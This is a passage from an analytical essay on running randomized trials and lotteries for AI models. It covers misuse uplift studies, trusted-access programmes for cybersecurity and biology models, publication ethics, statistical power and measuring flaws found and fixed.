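The argument for a lottery is weaker when some applicants have stronger claims than others, or when the goal isn't to satisfy claims. A power company may have no stronger moral claim to a hacking model than a games company, but more people would benefit if the power company fixed its software. An AI company that wants to protect the public should then prefer the power company. The AI company has a reason to draw lots only when applicants seem about equally useful, or when it can't tell who would do the most good.

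Medical ethics also has a rule that doctors may randomize patients only if they are uncertain which treatment is better. Most doctors have a hunch, so requiring each doctor to be uncertain would stop almost every trial. In *Equipoise and the Ethics of Clinical Research* (1987), Benjamin Freedman argued that a trial is acceptable while informed experts in the profession disagree, provided it could help settle the disagreement.

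Workplace trials easily met this condition in early 2025, when experts expected AI to speed up METR's programmers and it slowed them down. It is harder to meet now for tasks where few people doubt that AI helps. But the condition rests on a doctor's duty to give each patient good care, and employers have no equivalent duty to give everyone the best software. There may also be real uncertainty about effects other than speed, such as whether junior staff learn less when they have AI.

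### Withholding a useful tool

Workers who lose a lottery can suffer if their employer compares them with colleagues who won. An employer can prevent this by leaving the trial period out of performance reviews. It should also let staff refuse to take part without telling their manager, since people find it hard to say no to someone who sets their pay.

The standard reply to complaints about withholding access is that people who lose the lottery will get it later. This is convincing when places are scarce. If a company can serve only 200 of 600 people this spring, 400 will have to wait regardless, and the lottery only decides which 400. But if the company could serve everyone at once, the experiment causes the wait, and the researchers need a better justification.

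Delayed access is also a poor remedy when the benefit depends on timing. Later access can't restore what a student loses by getting an AI tutor only after the final exam, or what a patient loses when their illness becomes untreatable during the wait. A school could instead randomize which topics each student studies with the tutor, so that everyone has it for half of the course. Medical researchers can give one group normal care and the other normal care plus AI, but they should stop the trial early if the results show that one group is clearly worse off.

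### When the treatment is dangerous knowledge

In misuse research, the ethical problem is often what the treatment group learns. Someone who learns to produce a harmless virus has practised skills that could help them produce a harmful one. The control group may learn these skills too. In the Active Site laboratory trial, five people without AI completed the core tasks.

All 153 participants in that trial gave written consent. According to Hong and colleagues, the researchers told people they could withdraw and still be paid for the time they had spent, and excluded anyone who refused random assignment. Participants could use the study's AI models only during sessions, and the researchers kept the chat logs.

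Participants can consent to risks to themselves, but not on behalf of strangers who might catch a disease that a participant later made. How much a trial adds to that risk depends on what participants could have learned without it. A trial of a public chatbot adds little beyond equipment and paid time to practise, because participants could ask the chatbot the same questions at home. A trial that switches off a model's safety filters, as this one did, adds more.

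Screening can reduce the risk but can't remove it. Hong and colleagues' eligibility criteria cover age, availability, English, laboratory experience and willingness to follow the rules, but not intent. A background check could exclude people with a record of violence, but not someone who becomes dangerous five years later. If one person in 100,000 would ever misuse such skills, a random group of 150 people would have a 0.15% chance of including one. But volunteers aren't a random group, and an advertisement that promised to teach people to make viruses might attract people who want to do harm.

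An ethics board, Advarra, approved the trial's protocol and every amendment. These boards mainly protect participants. Under American federal rules, they should not count the possible long-range effects of applying a study's findings among its risks, so a board could approve a trial whose published results would help attackers.

Active Site therefore also had an advisory board of experts in biosecurity, virology and national security. Its members advised on the design, assessed the ethical risks of publishing, and authorized publication. Two of the trial's funders each had a representative on the board. One of these funders was the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, whose members might prefer a reassuring result. Nothing suggests this affected the paper, and the funders had no authority over the trial's design. But a future board could avoid the doubt by letting funders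 advise on security but not vote on publication.

### What researchers can publish

Full reporting can conflict with security. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* bases its 33 guidelines on five principles, one of which is that outsiders should be able to see what researchers did, repeat the analysis and check the findings. It warns that studies often leave out prompts, settings, model versions and changes to the original plan. In a misuse trial, however, some of those prompts could serve as instructions for misuse.

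*STREAM (ChemBio)* offers a way around this for benchmark tests. A company can leave the sensitive details out of its public report and give them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, which adds its own statement to the report. The standard's requirements don't cover randomized trials, although an appendix gives preliminary guidance on them. The same arrangement could work for trials if the independent body can criticize the study as well as confirm it.

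Researchers can safely publish the time limit, the number of people in each group, how they assigned participants, what the control group could use, which model and safeguards they tested, and the success rates. With these details, readers can judge most of the trial without seeing the prompts. But one person whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed complained that system cards often omit whether participants had a day or a week.

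Secrecy can also make AI look safer than it is, if researchers publish trials that find no uplift and withhold those that find a lot. They can limit this bias by registering each trial before it starts and promising to publish at least the size of the effect. Companies may resist such a promise. Paskov and colleagues report that researchers need enough bargaining power to get contracts that guarantee their right to publish.

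### Which experiments are acceptable

| Experiment | Who could be harmed | Whether to run it |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteers attempt safe stand-in tasks with or without AI | Mostly the volunteers; others if the skills transfer | Yes, with ethical review and security limits |
| Vetted professionals get a restricted model now or later | People who rely on those who wait; victims if an approved user misuses it | Sometimes, if places are scarce |
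| A company removes safeguards for randomly chosen members of the public | Anyone | No |

Randomly removing public safeguards would give the clearest evidence of what they prevent, but nobody should do it because the trial would have to cause attacks to measure the effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling in rare attacks, a trial needs about 24 attacks in the control group and 48 in an equally large treatment group, so it would cause about 24 extra attacks. A larger trial would need just as many, because precision depends on the number of attacks.

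A company could more easily defend giving stricter safeguards to randomly chosen users, as long as its existing safeguards are good enough for everyone. It would learn how often the stricter filters block legitimate work, but almost nothing about serious attacks, because too few users attempt them.

Delaying access for vetted professionals is the most interesting case, because AI companies already run programmes that do it for other reasons.

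### How companies choose trusted users

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, updated in October 2026, relaxes the hacking safeguards on its models for approved users. It has three tiers.

| Tier | Intended users | Users per organization | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Security staff, software maintainers, individual researchers | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Teams that test security by attacking it with permission | Up to 75 | Two weeks, but longer at present because of high demand |
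| Specialized Access | Teams authorized to test critical systems such as power grids | Up to 25 | None; the US government helps with the review |

Individuals can apply only for Defense Access and may have to show a government ID. A security firm can qualify for Red Team Access with a recognized accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a flaw. An in-house team must document its company's security programme and confirm that someone with authority over the target approves each test in advance.

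Anthropic was more selective with Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026 and gave a small group of organizations early access to Claude Mythos Preview for defensive work. The company explained that a successful attack on any partner's code could be catastrophic, according to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*. Partners also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements.

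OpenAI weighs an applicant's identity, the risks, the intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more widely. In biology, OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* asks for a verifiable affiliation and a research purpose that fits the institution's mission. It also asks organizations about their controls against misuse by staff. For GPT-Rosalind, a more capable life-sciences model, OpenAI's *Request access* describes a limited release to institutions with clear public benefit, strong safety oversight and secure systems. Applicants OpenAI can't accept now may be eligible later.

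None of these published rules includes a random draw, and no company appears to have run or proposed a lottery in a trusted-access programme. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees made the nearest proposal, which was for companies to plan phased releases with academics. The lottery described below is therefore an illustration.

A lottery would suit Red Team Access better than Defense Access. Defense Access has no default user limit and aims for a decision within two days, so a lottery there would create an unnecessary wait. Red Team Access already has a queue because applications take time to review, so Anthropic could randomize the order of its reviews without delaying the average one. Applicants who qualify for a lower tier receive it while they wait, so the control group would have some access, and the trial would measure what the higher tier adds.

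Credits may be even easier to allocate by lottery, because a fixed fund runs out. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced $35 million in credits, partly for organizations that fix flaws in open-source software. If more good projects applied than the fund could support, a draw among them would be fair and would let researchers measure what the credits achieved.

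### A lottery for 600 applicants

Suppose a company has vetted 600 applicants for a restricted security model but can support only 200 of them now. It chooses 200 by lottery, and the other 400 get access after six months. Each applicant is an organization or an independent researcher, so colleagues in the same organization get access at the same time.

The company should finish vetting applicants before the draw, so that it never admits anyone by lottery whom it would otherwise reject. It should also ask applicants before the draw for consent to use their data, because disappointed losers might refuse more often than winners if asked afterwards. It should make clear that refusing won't affect an applicant's chances.

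The smallest effect of the offer that the trial would have an 80% chance of detecting, in standard deviations, is

2.8 × √(1/200 + 1/400) ≈ 0.24

As in the earlier sample-size formula, the 2.8 comes from the usual 5% significance level and 80% power. Two equal groups of 300 would lower the figure only to 0.23, so the uneven split reduces precision only slightly.

Some winners won't use the model, and some losers will get a similar one from another company. On most of its products, Anthropic requires an administrator to switch on access after approval, so even winners who want to use the model may start late. If winning raises use by 50 percentage points, the smallest detectable effect on compliers (people who use the model only if they win) is 0.24 ÷ 0.5, or about 0.49 when 0.24 is left unrounded.

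*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets a stricter significance level of 0.5% for novel causal claims. At that level, the smallest detectable effects rise to about 0.32 for the offer and 0.63 for use. Researchers can more than offset this increase by using records of applicants' earlier work. If past and later results have a correlation of 0.7, adjusting for past results cuts all of these figures by almost 30%.

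A lottery could leave the public less safe. In *Beyond Glasswing*, Ee and Kraprayoon (2026) argue for triage, which would send help first to defenders who serve many customers or whose failure would do the most damage. Suppose that, with the model, 200 of 600 applicants would each fix six extra serious flaws in six months, and the other 400 would each fix three.

| How the company fills 200 places | Extra flaws fixed in six months | Smallest detectable effect of the offer |
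|---|---|---|
| All by priority | 1,200 | No random comparison |
| 100 by priority, 100 by lottery | 960 | 0.31 |
| All by lottery | 800 | 0.24 |

A company could reasonably choose the mixed version. It would guarantee places to the 100 most critical applicants, leave them out of the comparison, and draw lots among the other 500.

But the table is based on the assumption that the company knows who would fix the most flaws. Ee and Kraprayoon themselves point out that hospitals and utilities often lack the staff and money to make use of a new tool. If those organizations got the first places and didn't use them, giving them priority could lead to fewer fixes than choosing applicants at random. A lottery would help show which applicants make good use of access, and the company could then set better priorities for the next round.

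The company also needs an emergency rule that gives a waiting organization immediate access if attackers break into it. Researchers would still count that organization in the control group, which would make the intention-to-treat effect slightly smaller. Each applicant should enter only one draw, so that reapplying doesn't improve its odds.

### Counting flaws found and fixed

The nearest real evidence comes from Project Glasswing. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compared 13 Glasswing firms with 267 Chinese firms, which Anthropic's terms bar from using its models. After the launch, the Glasswing firms' disclosures of software flaws rose by about 120% relative to those of the Chinese firms, or about 36 extra flaws per firm each month.

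Anthropic chose the Glasswing firms, so the result depends on which firms they are compared with. The rise was only about 40% when measured against 26 large firms outside China, with a 95% confidence interval that just includes zero. That comparison ended in May because some of those 26 firms may have gained access in June. Mosk found no similar rise in a mock analysis dated a year earlier, which supports the main result. But the firms with access may still have differed from the others in ways that only began to matter in 2026, a doubt that choosing firms by lottery would remove.

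Mosk's data also show that it would be hard to detect an effect by simply counting flaws. Among researchers credited with at least one flaw before the launch, the average was 0.15 flaws a month, with a standard deviation of 2.1, because a few people find a great many. Even if each person's results were unrelated from month to month, the standard deviation over six months would be about 5.2. An effect of 0.24 standard deviations would then be 1.3 flaws per person, so the lottery could reliably detect only an effect that more than doubled the six-month average of 0.9.

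A yes-or-no outcome is less sensitive to a few very productive researchers. If 30% of the control group fixed at least one serious flaw in six months, the trial could detect a rise to about 42%. The analysis could also use the logarithm of one plus the count, as Mosk did for firms, though the result is harder to explain to a hospital's board.

A flaw that someone finds but nobody fixes may still help an attacker, so the trial should separately record how many flaws applicants report, how many the software's maintainers confirm, how many they fix, and how soon users install the fixes. It should also record false alarms, because maintainers spend time checking them.

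Public records would miss much of this within six months. Researchers commonly give a vendor about 90 days to prepare a fix before they publish a flaw. Anthropic reported that its Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws within a month, most of them still undisclosed, while Mosk's estimate implies only about 470 extra disclosures a month. Mosk found no sign that vendors were slower to fix flaws that outsiders reported, but a backlog could have built up among unpublished flaws. The lottery's organizers would need confidential counts from applicants, and should store only the number and severity of unfixed flaws, because an attacker who stole descriptions of the flaws could exploit them.

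Competition between applicants is another problem. After the launch, researchers who had previously worked only on Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws there and about two and a half times as many in other code. A lottery loser can't get credit for a flaw that a winner finds first, so comparing their totals would exaggerate the benefit of access. Before the draw, each applicant could instead name the software it intends to protect, and evaluators could then count every flaw fixed in that software, whoever found it. Applicants who name the same software should win or lose together.

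A biology lottery would be harder to evaluate. Developing a drug takes years, whereas software flaws can be fixed in days, so researchers running a six-month trial of a model such as GPT-Rosalind would have to count smaller steps, such as experiments that another laboratory repeats successfully. Far fewer than 600 institutions might qualify. If 60 took part and a third were admitted first, the smallest detectable effect of offering access would be about 0.77 standard deviations.

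### What it would show about defenders and attackers

The lottery would show whether earlier access helps vetted defenders protect software, compared with the tools they already have. Ee and Kraprayoon also suggest sending engineers to work inside organizations that can't easily adopt new tools. Researchers could test this with a second draw that gives 100 of the 200 winners such help, and could detect an effect as small as about 0.40 standard deviations. The company would learn whether to spend more on access or on engineers.

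A lottery for restricted models would reveal little about attackers. The applicants have passed identity checks, work on systems they have permission to test, and know that the company monitors them. Paskov and colleagues point out that researchers can't recruit the malicious people they most want to study. Vetted professionals are especially poor substitutes for novices, who may gain more or less from AI than professionals do.

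A defender has to find and fix many flaws, whereas an attacker may need only one that a victim hasn't fixed. A model that doubled the number of flaws each side found could therefore still help attackers more, if defenders couldn't install the fixes in time. The lottery would measure only how much the model helps defenders, so it couldn't show which side gains more.

Counting attacks wouldn't fill the gap, because exploited flaws are rare. Before Glasswing, attackers exploited about 1.4% of the participating firms' flaws within a month of disclosure, so 1,000 flaws would yield about 14 cases. After the launch, that share fell by about two-thirds relative to Chinese firms, but the number of exploited flaws did not change relative to other large firms. If firms disclose twice as many flaws and attackers exploit the same number, the share halves even though attacks haven't fallen. Mosk's result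 is good evidence that the extra disclosures didn't help attackers much, but it only covers attackers who didn't have Mythos.

### Who would run the lottery

Only the AI company can grant access and see who uses the model, but it has an interest in the result. So a university or a government institute could choose in advance which outcomes to measure, collect the data and publish the findings. An independent statistician could run the draw, as in the Active Site trial, whose statistician used a public source of random numbers at times registered beforehand. Applicants who lost could then check that nobody had picked the winners by hand.

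A lottery would give the company evidence that outsiders might believe. Ee and Kraprayoon note that restricting a model makes its developer's claims about it hard to verify. A published draw would also partly answer the concern of Aspen Digital, a policy group that wants public rules for early access and warns against preferential releases. OpenAI already promises in *Trusted Access for Cyber* to adjust access based on what it learns from early participants, and a control group would make those findings more reliable, which could help the company improve its programme.

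Companies would also have reasons to refuse to run a lottery. Suppose attackers break into a hospital in its fifth month on the waiting list. The hospital's lawyers would ask why its protection had been left to chance, and might not accept the answer that there were only 200 places. A company that chose by priority could at least give a reason for making the hospital wait, even if that reason was mistaken.

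The results could also be awkward for the company. If the trial showed no benefit, customers might question the model's price. If it showed a large benefit, organizations still waiting would demand immediate access, and governments might take the result as a sign that the model would be dangerous if misused, even though the trial hadn't measured that. A company would more readily agree to a lottery before it knew how well the model worked, and it should commit then to publishing the results.
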